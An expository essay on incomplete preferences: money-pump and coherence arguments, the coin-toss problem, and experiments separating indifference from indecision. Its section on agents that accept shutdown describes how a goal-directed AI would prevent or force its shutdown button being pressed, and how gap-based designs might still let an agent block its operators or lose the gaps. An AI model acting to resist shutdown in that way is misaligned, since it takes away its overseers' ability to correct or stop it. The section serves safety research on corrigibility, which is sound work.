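According to Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Ruth Chang suggested the two-step version in 1997. Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, was responding to a common argument in that field that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility. Its proponents claim that certain theorems show that an agent that doesn't do so risks following a plan that is worse, by its own standards, than another it could have followed.

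Thornley examined the theorems cited to show that agents who don't maximize expected utility risk sure losses or inferior plans, and found none that shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states which axioms an expected-utility maximizer satisfies and does not mention losses. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns inferior plans, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The remaining arguments for completeness are money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

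The stamp collector with cyclic preferences strictly prefers every swap she makes. The job-seeker's preferences allow both of her swaps but require neither, so she could have kept A-plus or stopped at B. Thornley calls this kind of money pump non-forcing.

She can also protect herself with a policy of never taking an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. If she gives up A-plus for B, she then refuses to swap B for A. Refusing doesn't make her worse off by her own standards, since she doesn't prefer A to B.

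Thornley argues that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. With this foresight, she turns down X for a choice between Y and Z only if at least one of them is no worse than X. Suppose Y is worse than X, so the policy requires her to take Z. This goes against her preferences only if she prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and she would not have turned X down.

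She may still lose if she doesn't know which trades are coming. Thornley answers that such a loss reflects a lack of information and need not mean her preferences are defective. A person with complete preferences can also lose for lack of information, for example by selling a house the week before its value doubles.

Not everyone accepts that a non-forcing pump is harmless. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson claims to have found a compelling money pump for completeness. As Thornley points out, Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms of expected utility assume completeness, so his case for those axioms also depends on this pump. Gustafsson has since acknowledged, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025), that money pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles. On balance, the pump shows that an agent with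 gaps should keep track of what it has given up, but not that the agent should have no gaps.

### Contracting the gaps away

An agent can also lose by refusing trades. Suppose the job-seeker holds A and accepts a trade only if she strictly prefers what she would get. She turns down B and so can never swap B for A-plus. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, use losses of this kind to argue that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to get rid of those gaps.

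They treat such an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. In their example, John and David have to share a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least, but they disagree about three other toppings.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair does too. The pair doesn't rank anchovy against either topping. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

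Suppose the pair is equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they start with mushroom, someone will offer anchovy, and if they start with anchovy, someone will offer pepperoni. With both vetoes in force, they keep what they have, which gives David an average utility of 2 and John 1.5. If they sign a contract giving up both vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2. The contract in effect replaces mushroom with pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged.

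The sums balance because the two offers are equally common. If offers of pepperoni were much more common, David would give up too much anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow the contract to be randomized, so that David, for example, gives up his veto only with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that the pair gets anchovy as often as before. After the draw, the pair has a complete ranking. They conclude that gaps are unstable whenever an agent ranks one option above another and ranks neither against a third, which is also the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

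In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto rule and that an agent with gaps can choose differently. His alternative, the Caprice Rule, compares whole sequences of trades. The agent rules out a sequence if another available one ends with something at least as good according to all its utility functions and better according to at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. Under this rule, an agent that holds A and knows it can trade through B to A-plus will not stay with A, even without a contract.

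Thornley added that if the agent can't see the later trade, it won't know that it missed A-plus and so has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answered that this leaves out the usual case, in which an agent plans for the future without knowing which trades it will be able to make. For example, when someone offers David and John anchovy, they may not know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni.

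Thornley showed that filling a short-sighted agent's preference gaps in advance need not help. Suppose that in one of two equally likely situations, an agent that takes A misses A-plus, and in the other, an agent that takes B misses B-plus. If the agent takes A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. Filling the gap reduces this chance only if the designer thinks one situation is more likely than the other. Designers often will, so Wentworth and Lorell's argument remains fairly strong for agents that cannot plan, though it is weaker for agents that can.

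### Acting as if the gaps were filled

Another objection to Thornley's policy of remembering rejected options is that it fills in an agent's missing preferences one decision at a time. Before any trades, the job-seeker had no ranking of A and B. Once she has given up A-plus for B, she refuses A, just as she would if she preferred B. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post raised this objection with Thornley. He agreed that the agent moves toward complete preferences, but thought it would need to face a very wide range of choices to reach them, and might never do so.

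Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a more formal defence. Under Petersen's rule, dynamic strong maximality, the agent considers the plans acceptable to it now and picks one that no other such plan beat at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and knows the choices ahead never ends up with something worse than it could have had. A similar result covers chance events to which the agent can assign probabilities.

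Petersen addresses whether the rule fills the gaps by separating what the agent may choose from what it does choose. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water. The job-seeker's refusal of A is similar. Someone who preferred B to A would always refuse A, but the job-seeker refuses it only if she has already turned down A-plus or something else better than A. No fixed ranking of the three offers reproduces that behaviour.

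The reply is weaker when an agent meets choices it had never thought of. If it gave up A-plus for B, thinking it had no more choices to make, and A then turned up unexpectedly, the rule would require it to keep B. Petersen calls this constraint "trammelling" and proves a limit on it. The proof covers cases where we can sort options into classes so that the agent ranks any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. In these cases, the agent's choice always remains arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. If A and A-plus are in one class and B is in another, its choice remains arbitrary among at least two options.

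This condition on classes is restrictive. The job-seeker ranks an offer of (10, 3) above both A and B, so that offer would have to share a class with each of them, but A and B can't share a class because they are unranked. Petersen's limit therefore does not apply to her when the list includes (10, 3).

### The coin-toss problem

So far the job-seeker has known what each option would bring. In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare described a case in which the chooser does not know this, and two appealing ways of reasoning give opposite answers.

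A recruiter tosses a coin and, out of her sight, puts A's contract in one box and B's in the other. He then adds a point of pay to whichever contract is in the left box and tells her so. The left box therefore holds either A-plus or B-plus, where B-plus is now (3, 8), and the right box holds the other job without the extra pay. She can take one box.

| Coin | Left box | Right box | Utilities at w = 0.4 | Utilities at w = 0.6 |
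|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A-plus (9, 2) | B (2, 8) | 4.8 and 5.6 | 6.2 and 4.4 |
| Tails | B-plus (3, 8) | A (8, 2) | 6.0 and 4.4 | 5.0 and 5.6 |
| Average | | | 5.4 and 5.0 | 5.6 and 5.0 |

Every utility function in her set assigns the left box a higher expected utility than the right box. With a weight of w on pay, the left box has an expected utility of 5 + w and the right box has 5. But she does not rank A-plus against B, which are the contents if the coin landed heads, or B-plus against A, which are the contents if it landed tails. So she knows that she would not prefer either box if she could look inside.

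Hare leans towards the view that she must take the left box. This follows from a theory he calls prospectism, on which an act is permissible only if it has the highest expected utility under some coherent completion of the agent's preferences. He compares the case with one in which a coin toss decides whether a single box holds A or B, and she can take the box with or without an extra dollar. She clearly ought to take the dollar. Taking the left box in the two-box case gives her the same extra dollar and the same chances of A and B, so if only the chances of each outcome matter, she ought to take the left box.

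Bales and colleagues hold that she may take either. They call an act competitive if, in every possible state, its outcome is no worse than any alternative's, and they hold that competitive acts are always permissible. The right box is competitive, since its contents are no worse than the left's whichever way the coin fell. If there is only one box, this reasoning no longer permits leaving the dollar, because A with a dollar is better than A, and B with a dollar is better than B. Miriam Schoenfield defended a similar conclusion in 2014 in terms of value instead of preference. In her view, if someone is certain that one option won't turn out better than another, concern for how things actually turn out gives no reason to insist on that option.

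Rabinowicz's analysis says that the better option is the one every reasonable person prefers, which leads to Hare's verdict. If reasonable people maximize expected utility with weights between 0.4 and 0.6, they all prefer the left box, so it is better even though its contents are certain to be on a par with those of the right box.

Bales and colleagues challenge Hare with cases where the odds are uneven. Suppose a die replaces the coin, and the left box holds A-plus with a chance of one in six and B-plus otherwise. Prospectism now permits either box. At a weight of 0.4 the left box scores 5.8 and the right box 4.6, but at 0.6 the left box scores 5.2 and the right box 5.4. In the one-box case, she must still take the dollar whatever the odds. Bales and colleagues find this mismatch surprising, but it follows from how the choice affects her chances of getting A or B. With uneven odds, choosing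 a box is partly choosing between A and B, which she can't rank. With one box, or with two boxes and a fair coin, the chances of A and B are the same whatever she does, and only the improvement differs.

Much of the dispute concerns whether an agent should defer to her better-informed self. Francis and Gustafsson argue that she should not always do so. If one bet pays A-plus on heads and A on tails, and another pays the reverse, she should be indifferent between them before she knows how the coin fell, even though she will prefer one of them once she knows. Similarly, someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet at all knows that one of the bets would turn out better than not betting, but it may still be wiser not to bet.

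They also think she should care about the considerations behind her preferences, such as pay and free time, and not only about which outcome she prefers overall. Free time favours neither box, because the two are equally likely to hold the job with more of it. Pay favours the left box, and nothing she cares about favours the right one.

Bales and colleagues had already argued against this kind of reasoning with an example. A woman has lost her clothes in a fire. A charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. It adds a dollar to the right-hand box. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left-hand box, and the charity also adds a suit to both boxes. The woman wants a suit together with casual clothes far more than anything else, and only the left-hand box can give her that. Yet the two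 boxes offer equal chances of each voucher and of a suit, and the right-hand box has the extra dollar. If she counts considerations one by one, she mistakenly chooses the right-hand box, because the value of a suit depends on what comes with it. In the job example, utility is a weighted sum of pay and free time, so this problem can't arise there.

Francis and Gustafsson's other argument uses transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which lets an agent ignore any state in which two gambles have the same result. It doesn't depend on separating considerations. Let W be a job with no pay and no free time, and consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

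| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | W |
| 2 | W | B | A |
| 3 | B | W | A |
| 4 | B | A | W |

Gambles 1 and 2 differ only in which of two equally likely states yields A and which yields W. A is plainly better than W, so the two are comparable, and it seems safe to be indifferent about which state yields which. The same reasoning applies to gambles 2 and 3, which differ by swapping B and W, and to gambles 3 and 4, which differ by swapping A and W. By transitivity, she is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give W in state 3, so she can ignore that state. She must therefore be indifferent between getting A in state 1 and B in state 2, and getting B in state 1 and A in state 2.

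The same holds for a fair coin. She is indifferent between the right box and a box with its two possible contents swapped, which holds A on heads and B on tails. The left box is better than the swapped box in both states, since it holds A-plus rather than A on heads and B-plus rather than B on tails. By transitivity, she must prefer the left box to the right one.

Anyone who says she is permitted to take the right box must therefore reject one of these steps. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (Doody, 2019) reaches the related result that any plausible theory will violate transitivity if it says an agent shouldn't rank option A below option B when A never does worse than B. This is a serious problem for most theorists who accept gaps, because they do so in order to keep transitivity. The unanimity rule, which has independence built in, already favours the left box.

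That rule has a consequence some people find strange. Francis and Gustafsson imagine a choice between a job offer with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, and an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values salary and holiday linearly should prefer the first offer, even though she may not prefer it to either of the gamble's possible results. The coin toss that beats job E works the same way.

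### Agents that accept being shut down

Thornley has proposed deliberately using preference gaps in the design of artificial agents. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In 2024 he proved that these aims conflict for a wide class of agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the conditions, which include transitivity, planning ahead, and caring about what results from interfering with the button but not about the interference itself. Such an agent will prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed.

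Thornley's solution is an agent that has preferences only between trajectories (complete courses of events) of the same length. For example, it prefers collecting four coins in an hour to collecting three in an hour, but it has no preference between an hour in which it collects four coins and a minute in which it collects one.

Thornley explains in an online comment why indifference between different lengths would not work. A useful agent has to prefer some plans to others. Suppose it is indifferent between shutting down now and continuing for an hour with three coins. If it also prefers four coins in that hour to three, it must by transitivity prefer the four-coin hour to shutting down. It then has a reason to resist the button whenever it expects to get even slightly more than three coins. With a preference gap instead of indifference, it can prefer four coins to three without ranking either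 against shutting down.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the problem as a game between a person and a machine that tries to satisfy the person's preferences. Each act comes with an instruction to shut down or not. One condition is that preferences about acts should not depend on preferences about shutting down, and vice versa.

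A gap alone doesn't make an agent safe. Continuing and shutting down may both be maximal, and an agent that always continued would then break no rule of maximal choice. The design therefore also needs the agent to choose between lengths at random. According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this in 2026 with agents that learn from rewards. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could make the game last longer by stepping on a button. Cullen and colleagues scored each agent on two measures, where Pr(l) is the probability that its game has length l:

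- Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), which is highest when every possible length is equally likely.
- Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × (average coins collected in games of length l ÷ the most it could expect to collect in that time).

The agents trained for these goals came close to the best possible score on both. Thorstad objects that the usefulness score hides a loss. Suppose the short game allows one coin and the long game allows two.

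| Behaviour | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lengthens the game | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Lengthens it half the time | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both agents get the maximum score for usefulness, because each collects all the coins it can in the time it has. If the long game had 100 coins, the first agent would collect 100 and the second an average of 50.5. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues recognise the difference between their measure and ordinary usefulness. The second agent's loss of coins is hard to prevent, because an agent that lengthened its game whenever this brought more coins would have the preference that the design is meant to exclude. A delivery robot trained like the second agent might recharge its battery on only half the days it needed to.

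Thorstad also questions whether a remedy with such drawbacks is necessary. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, either because it cares about what people want or because it takes the request as a sign of danger. This works only if the agent has such concerns, and Thornley's design does not require them.

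A commenter on Petersen's post raises a different problem. An agent might choose at random between a plan in which someone presses the button and a plan in which nobody does, and then carry out whichever it picked. If it picked the second, it would stop its operators from pressing the button. For shutdown, what the agent does after choosing matters more than whether it could have chosen otherwise.

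Thornley himself notes a further weakness, which is that agents might let their preference gaps close. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, because changing them would lead to choices that look worse by their present standards. This reason may not apply to gaps. If an agent with no ranking of x and y came to prefer x, it would choose x, which is no worse by its present standards than choosing y. Thornley suggested training agents to value keeping their current pattern of preferences, but said he would not want to rely on this.

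## Detecting indifference and indecision in people's choices

Suppose the job-seeker signs for A on Friday, when she could have signed for B. An economist who sees only her signature cannot tell whether she preferred A, ranked the two as equals, or had no ranking and picked one because of the deadline. Seeing her choose again would not help much, because if she picks B the next time, she may be indifferent or undecided, or she may have made a mistake.

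The difference between indifference and indecision matters to anyone who acts on other people's preferences. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, gives the example of three residents choosing between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each resident can name only one option, Basel and Cora may both happen to name the playground, which would win two to one even though the trees would be better for Anna and no worse for the others. If residents can name both options, Basel and Cora would do so, and the trees would win three to two. Gerasimou suggests that if Basel and Cora were undecided instead, it might be better to delay the vote and give them information that could help them decide.

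### Naming more than one option

We can learn more from a choice by letting people name every option they would accept. Suppose the job-seeker names all the maximal offers on a menu, meaning those she does not rank below any other available offer. Economists call this undominated choice.

| Menu | Offers she names |
|---|---|
| A, A-plus | A-plus |
| A, B | A and B |
| B, A-plus | B and A-plus |
| A, B, A-plus | B and A-plus |

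These choices break a standard consistency condition. If someone names X from a menu that includes Y, the condition requires that whenever she names Y from another menu that includes X, she names X too. The job-seeker names A when B is available, but from the last menu she names B and leaves out A. Someone who ranked A and B as equals would name both or neither, so the job-seeker must be undecided between them.

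In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) replaced this condition with a weaker one. A person may leave out an option only if she names another option and never names the omitted one when that other option is available. The job-seeker may leave out A when choosing from the last menu because she names A-plus, and she never names A when A-plus is available. She cannot leave out B, because she has named B when each of the other offers was available.

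As Gerasimou summarizes their criterion, a person is indifferent between two options only if she names both or neither whenever both are available. She is undecided only if she names one but not the other from some menu that includes both, and names the other from a different menu that includes both. Her choices from the four menus in the table meet the condition for indecision between A and B, but not between B and A-plus, since she names both B and A-plus whenever both are available. Another menu would show that she meets the condition for B and A-plus too. Suppose B-plus is B with slightly more free time. From a menu of A-plus, B and B-plus, she would name A-plus and B-plus but leave out B.

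This is the small-improvement test applied to choices. It needs a third option that she ranks against one of the pair but not the other. Eliaz and Ok call preferences "regular" if every gap comes with such an option. Without one, a gap and a tie can produce the same choices. For instance, the job-seeker would name both the white and the cream copy of a contract, or neither, whether she ranked them as equals or had somehow failed to rank them. Gerasimou notes that any undominated choices consistent with having ties are also consistent with having gaps in place of all those ties. The criterion can therefore show that A and B are not equals, but can show that two options are equals only if we assume her preferences are regular.

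The assumption that rankings are regular excludes a smaller share of them as the number of options grows. Gerasimou counted the transitive rankings that contain both a gap and a tie. Three options allow 3 such rankings, none of them regular. Four options allow 85, of which 54 are regular, and with seven options 83 per cent are regular.

### Paying to postpone

People can also reveal indecision by refusing to choose. In 2018 Gerasimou studied a rule he calls dominant choice, under which a person takes an option only if she ranks it at least as high as everything else on the menu, and otherwise postpones. The job-seeker would accept either of two copies of the same contract, but would postpone if offered A and B. She would still postpone if A-plus were added, but if an offer of (10, 3) were added too, she would take it because it beats the other three.

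Under this rule, two options are unranked exactly when she never takes either one while the other is available. Replacing a tie with a gap now makes her postpone instead of accepting either copy. We can therefore detect both indifference and indecision from choices without assuming regular preferences.

People also postpone choices for reasons other than indecision. The job-seeker might expect to learn more about the jobs, want to avoid the effort of deciding, or think that her tastes could change by next week. An experimenter can remove the first reason by giving her no new information, and can charge a small fee for postponing. An indifferent person has no reason to pay the fee, because either option would suit her now. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer studied this kind of costly postponement in 2006.

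Someone who is indifferent should also be content to let another person, or a random draw, choose for her. Gerasimou credits Danan with a formal treatment of this point in 2010. Someone who would pay to make the choice herself is not indifferent. But someone who gives up the choice may be either indifferent or undecided and glad not to have to decide.

Gerasimou sees a possible example of indecision in the United States Supreme Court, which since 1988 has had almost total freedom to decline cases. Hitt argued in 2019 that the justices can protect the consistency of their opinions by declining complex, many-sided cases. Gerasimou suggests that a judge may be unable to rank two cases if one is simpler and the other is more likely to produce good law. If she were indifferent between them, she should hear both kinds about equally often. But complex cases also take more work, so a judge with a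 complete ranking might decline them too.

### The gift-card experiment

Gerasimou tested both criteria in a laboratory at the University of St Andrews between 2019 and 2021. The 282 participants chose among six bundles, each containing two £10 gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, restaurants or a bookshop. They saw all 15 possible menus of two bundles, all 20 of three and all 15 of four. On each menu, they could tick as many bundles as they liked. Half the participants had to tick at least one, while the other half, the free-choice group, could instead answer "I'm not choosing now".

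At the end, one of the 50 menus, drawn at random, determined what each participant received.

| Earlier answer to the drawn menu | Bundle received | Cash received |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked every bundle | One at random | £2.40 |
| Ticked some, and now picks one of those | The one picked | £2.40 |
| Ticked some, and now picks a different one | The one picked | £1.20 |
| Postponed (free-choice group only) | Any one on the menu | £2.10 |

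Ticking everything was risky for anyone who preferred some bundles to others. Postponing cost 30 pence, but only if that menu came up, so the average cost of postponing once was 0.6 pence. Participants received no further information about the bundles. Nobody could leave for the first 50 minutes, so they gained little by rushing. Gerasimou excluded nine people who had always postponed or always ticked everything, which left 138 in the forced-choice group and 135 in the free-choice group.

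For each participant, he searched for the ranking of the six bundles that best matched the 50 answers. There are 4,683 complete rankings of six options, and 209,527 transitive rankings if gaps are allowed. To score an answer, he compared the bundles a person ticked with those a ranking predicted:

mismatch = 1 − (number of bundles in both sets ÷ number of bundles in either set)

If the ranking predicts that a person will choose both x and y, ticking both scores 0, ticking only x scores ½ and ticking only z scores 1. Gerasimou considered a person's choices well explained if their total score over all 50 menus was 5 or less. For each group, he also simulated 10,000 people choosing at random, and none scored below 13.

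| Best explanation | Forced choice | Free choice | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | 61 (44%) | 30 (22%) | 91 (33%) |
| Undominated choice with gaps | 16 (12%) | 7 (5%) | 23 (8%) |
| Dominant choice with gaps | 0 | 37 (27%) | 37 (14%) |
| None of these | 61 (44%) | 61 (45%) | 122 (45%) |

When a complete ranking fitted as well as one with gaps, Gerasimou chose the complete one. Even so, rankings with gaps best explained the choices of 60 of the 273 participants. Of the 37 people who fitted dominant choice, 30 had both gaps and ties. Of the 23 who fitted undominated choice, 16 had regular preferences, so Eliaz and Ok's criterion could separate their indifference from their indecision. Gerasimou describes this as the first documented separation of the two in actual choices.

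The evidence for gaps is weaker in the forced-choice group. When a ranking with gaps fitted best in that group, the best complete ranking was on average only 1.4 points worse over 50 menus. The difference in the free-choice group was 5.7 points, but a complete ranking never predicts postponement, so every postponement counts against it, whatever the person's reason.

Gerasimou checked whether the 37 people who fitted dominant choice could have done so by chance. For each of them, he simulated 10,000 random choosers who postponed at the same menus. Every participant scored better than at least 97.5 per cent of their simulated counterparts, usually by a wide margin. This shows that they followed a stable pattern when they did choose, but it doesn't explain why they postponed.

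Some details suggest that people who postponed weren't just saving effort. The postpone button was at the bottom of the list, and people often had to scroll down to reach it. They took about 6 seconds to postpone on menus of two bundles, 10 seconds on menus of three and 13 seconds on menus of four, so they seem to have looked at the bundles. But a fee averaging 0.6 pence would deter hardly anyone who found a menu tedious.

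### Were the ties real?

Of the participants whom Gerasimou's models explained well, 79 per cent had a ranking with at least one tie. This figure may be too high because of how he paid them. Someone who ticked two bundles out of three could postpone the choice between them until the end and still receive the full £2.40. Ticking two bundles left the choice to chance only when the menu had just two.

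Gerasimou acknowledges that participants could tick inferior bundles without losing money, but notes that this took extra time and effort. He also tested whether they were systematically keeping their options open, and found no notable sign of it.

His figures still suggest that people answered differently when they could choose later. The forced-choice group ticked both bundles on 16.2 per cent of the menus of two. A menu of three contains three pairs, so if people ticked bundles together only when they ranked neither above the other, the average menu of three should contain 3 × 0.162, or about 0.49, such pairs. But people ticked exactly two bundles on 47.3 per cent of these menus, which implies one such pair each time, and all three on 6.6 per cent, which implies three. That makes at least 0.67 pairs per menu, more than ties or gaps in a stable ranking can explain.

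The free-choice group also postponed less often on larger menus, doing so on 12 per cent of menus of two, 7 per cent of menus of three and 4 per cent of menus of four. We would expect this if undecided people preferred ticking several bundles to postponing. Another possible reason is that larger menus more often included a bundle that clearly beat the rest.

The problem is smaller for people whose answers closely fitted a ranking, but it remains. Each pair of bundles appeared together on one menu of two and on ten larger menus, so the best-fitting ranking could tie two bundles even if the person had ticked only one of them on the menu of two.

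People who tick every bundle on a menu may be undecided rather than indifferent. The forced-choice group did so on 8.5 per cent of menus, compared with 6.9 per cent in the free-choice group. The option to postpone should not affect an indifferent person's choice, so some of the extra cases may be undecided people who left the choice to chance. The difference is small, though, and the number of such menus per person did not differ significantly between the groups.

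### Gaps that close with practice

Many participants did not fit the same model throughout. Gerasimou split each person's answers into the first 25 and the last 25 and repeated the analysis on each half. Among the people whose choices he had counted as well explained, 65 per cent of the forced-choice group but only 20 per cent of the free-choice group fitted the same model in both halves and overall. Seventeen of the 74 people in this free-choice group began with a ranking that had gaps and ended with a complete one, while eight began with a complete ranking and ended with one that had gaps.

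Gerasimou suggests that some participants were learning their preferences as they went along. Since they received no new information about the gift cards, they could only have learned by thinking. It is hard to tell whether such a person started with no ranking and formed one, or had one all along but was uncertain what it was. A half-length record is also easier to misclassify, so some of the changes are probably noise.

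Gerasimou thinks that 21 of the 122 people whose choices none of the models explained may have been satisficing, or accepting the first option that seems good enough. They ticked only the first bundle, or bundles near the top of the list, more often than random choosers would. Across all participants, those who had to choose tended to tick bundles higher up the list than those who could postpone choosing.

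### Postponement and consistency

An earlier experiment, reported in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), also compared forced with free choice, but allowed participants to pick only one item from each menu. People who had to choose were less consistent than people who could postpone. Most of those who postponed departed from utility maximization mainly by postponing, and the choices they did make were fairly consistent. Dominant choice with gaps explained most of these people's behavior better than a complete ranking did. The paper also reports some evidence that forced choosers became more consistent during the session, which would narrow the difference between the groups.

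Participants could pick only one item, so these data could not separate indifference from missing preferences. In a 2016 draft, the researchers had asked people directly, after each choice between two items, whether they were indifferent or had a preference. They discarded answers that made indifference intransitive and treated the choices as strict preferences. This may have removed evidence of some missing preferences, since people who say "indifferent" when they are undecided will often give intransitive answers.

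Gerasimou's gift-card experiment produced a similar difference in consistency. If we ignore postponements, the choices of 13 per cent of the free-choice group fitted a complete ranking perfectly, compared with 4 per cent of the forced-choice group. Within the free-choice group, 14 of the 69 people who postponed at least once were perfectly consistent, compared with 3 of the 66 who never postponed. Allowing a mismatch of up to 5 points raised the figures for the free-choice and forced-choice groups to 59 and 51 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

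People who skip menus have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Gerasimou therefore simulated random choosers who skipped the same menus as the participants, and found that almost none were perfectly consistent. This rules out luck, but people with no gaps in their preferences could also skip menus and choose consistently. Suppose the job-seeker has a complete ranking but sometimes misjudges two offers when their utilities are close. If she postpones those decisions, she avoids the ones she is most likely to get wrong, and her remaining choices will look as consistent as if she had postponed because of a gap.

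Response times do not distinguish indifference from indecision. In both groups, people who took longer on average were less consistent. Psychologists often model a decision as a gradual accumulation of evidence for each option, which goes faster when one option is clearly better. A slow decision could therefore mean that two options have nearly the same utility, but it could also mean that the person has no ranking or is prone to second thoughts.

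### Paying for a coin toss

Another possible sign of indecision is a wish to leave the choice to chance. Gerasimou reviews experiments, including a 2019 study by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl, in which people faced the same pairs of lotteries more than once. The participants often switched from one lottery to the other, and some would pay a little to have a random draw decide.

An indifferent person who maximizes expected utility would not pay for a random draw between two options, because the draw is worth as much to her as either option. A person whose preference between the options is missing might accept a draw, but her preferences need not favor it. The job-seeker, for example, does not rank a coin toss between offers A and B against either offer.

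Someone with complete preferences may have a better reason to pay for a coin toss. In the earlier example, only one of the young firm and its rival will prosper. A job at either has an expected utility of 4.4 at worst, but a coin toss between the two jobs has an expected utility of 5 whatever the young firm's chance of survival. A cautious person who ranks options by their worst expected utility has complete preferences, and she prefers the toss to either job because it is a hedge.

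The experiment in *Difficult Decisions* was designed to allow for such explanations. The paper works out limits on how people could choose under uncertainty if they had complete preferences of very general kinds. Participants' choices that did not fit subjective expected utility, the standard theory for choices without stated odds, usually fell outside these wider limits too. Choices that suggested gaps in preferences also tended to go with deliberate randomization.

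In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney compared three explanations for why people mix their choices: hedging, incomplete preferences, and stochastic choice, meaning that choices vary by chance from one occasion to the next. Stochastic choice explained most of the mixing, while hedging and incomplete preferences each explained a small share.

Both results can be right, because gaps in preference may be common among people who depart from standard theory in one kind of task and still explain little of the randomization in another. But given Adeney's result, randomization is weak evidence for a gap unless the experiment also rules out hedging and ordinary variation.

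### Asking the same question in two ways

Researchers can also look for gaps by changing how they ask. To compare A (8, 2) with B (2, 8), we could ask the job-seeker to choose, or we could ask how much free time would make a job with pay of 2 exactly as good as A. Psychologists call the second method matching. If she says 8.5, she should choose A over B, because B has only 8 units of free time.

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes 1988 work in which Amos Tversky and colleagues found that people's answers differed systematically between choosing and matching. One of their studies concerned two hypothetical programs for dealing with a polluted beach. People's preferences can also change predictably when an experimenter describes the same options in different words.

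Gaps in people's preferences would explain why the two methods give different results. If the job-seeker's weight on pay can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, she has no ranking between A and a job with pay of 2 and free time above 6, up to the maximum of 10. A matching question requires one number, so her answer has to come from something other than her preferences, such as which feature the question draws to her attention. If she could answer with a range, the two methods might agree.

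But the same pattern could arise if a person has a complete ranking and one of the methods measures it badly. She may give too much weight to pay when she chooses, or too little when she matches, and still have a definite exchange rate between pay and free time. Some researchers keep completeness by limiting their theory to one method. For instance, Luce wrote in 2000 that he studied preferences as people express them in choices, not in judgments. This gives a usable theory of choice, but someone acting on the job-seeker's behalf still doesn't know which of her two answers to follow.

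Some AI systems learn people's preferences to guide decisions such as which patient should receive a donated organ. The methods often assume that people will state a strict preference, but many people can't, especially when a decision is a moral one. If a system requires an answer, it will record a preference for one patient whether or not the person had one. Adding a button for "I can't decide" prevents that error, but it doesn't show whether people pressed it because they think the patients have equal claims, can't weigh the claims against each other, or don't want to be responsible for the decision.

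## Stating uncertainty about values as a probability distribution

Someone who can't decide between two options may have a ranking of them that she doesn't know. Suppose the job-seeker's weight on pay is either 0.4 or 0.6, and she can't tell which. Her uncertainty may seem to make her values imprecise, but there is a short argument that it does not:

1. List every utility function that might be hers.
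2. Give each function a probability, so that the probabilities add up to one.
3. For each option, average the utilities that these functions assign to it, weighted by the probabilities.
4. The average is one number for each option, so the result is again a single utility function.

If pᵢ is the probability that uᵢ is her utility function, the averaged utility of an option X is U(X) = p₁u₁(X) + p₂u₂(X) + …. This is the usual formula for expected utility, with uncertainty about her values in place of uncertainty about the world. Savage handled the cook's ignorance about rotten eggs similarly, by adding the unanswered question to the description of the world.

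Philosophers apply the same formula to people who don't know which moral theory is true. In an example from Riedener's *Uncertain Values* (2021), Raphael has one pill, which can relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much worse pain of a donkey called Baldwin. He is unsure whether an animal's pain matters less than a human's. To put numbers on the case, suppose helping Martha has a value of 2 on either view, while helping Baldwin has a value of 1 if species matters and 10 if it doesn't. Even if Raphael thinks it 80 per cent likely that species matters, helping Baldwin has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, so he should help Baldwin.

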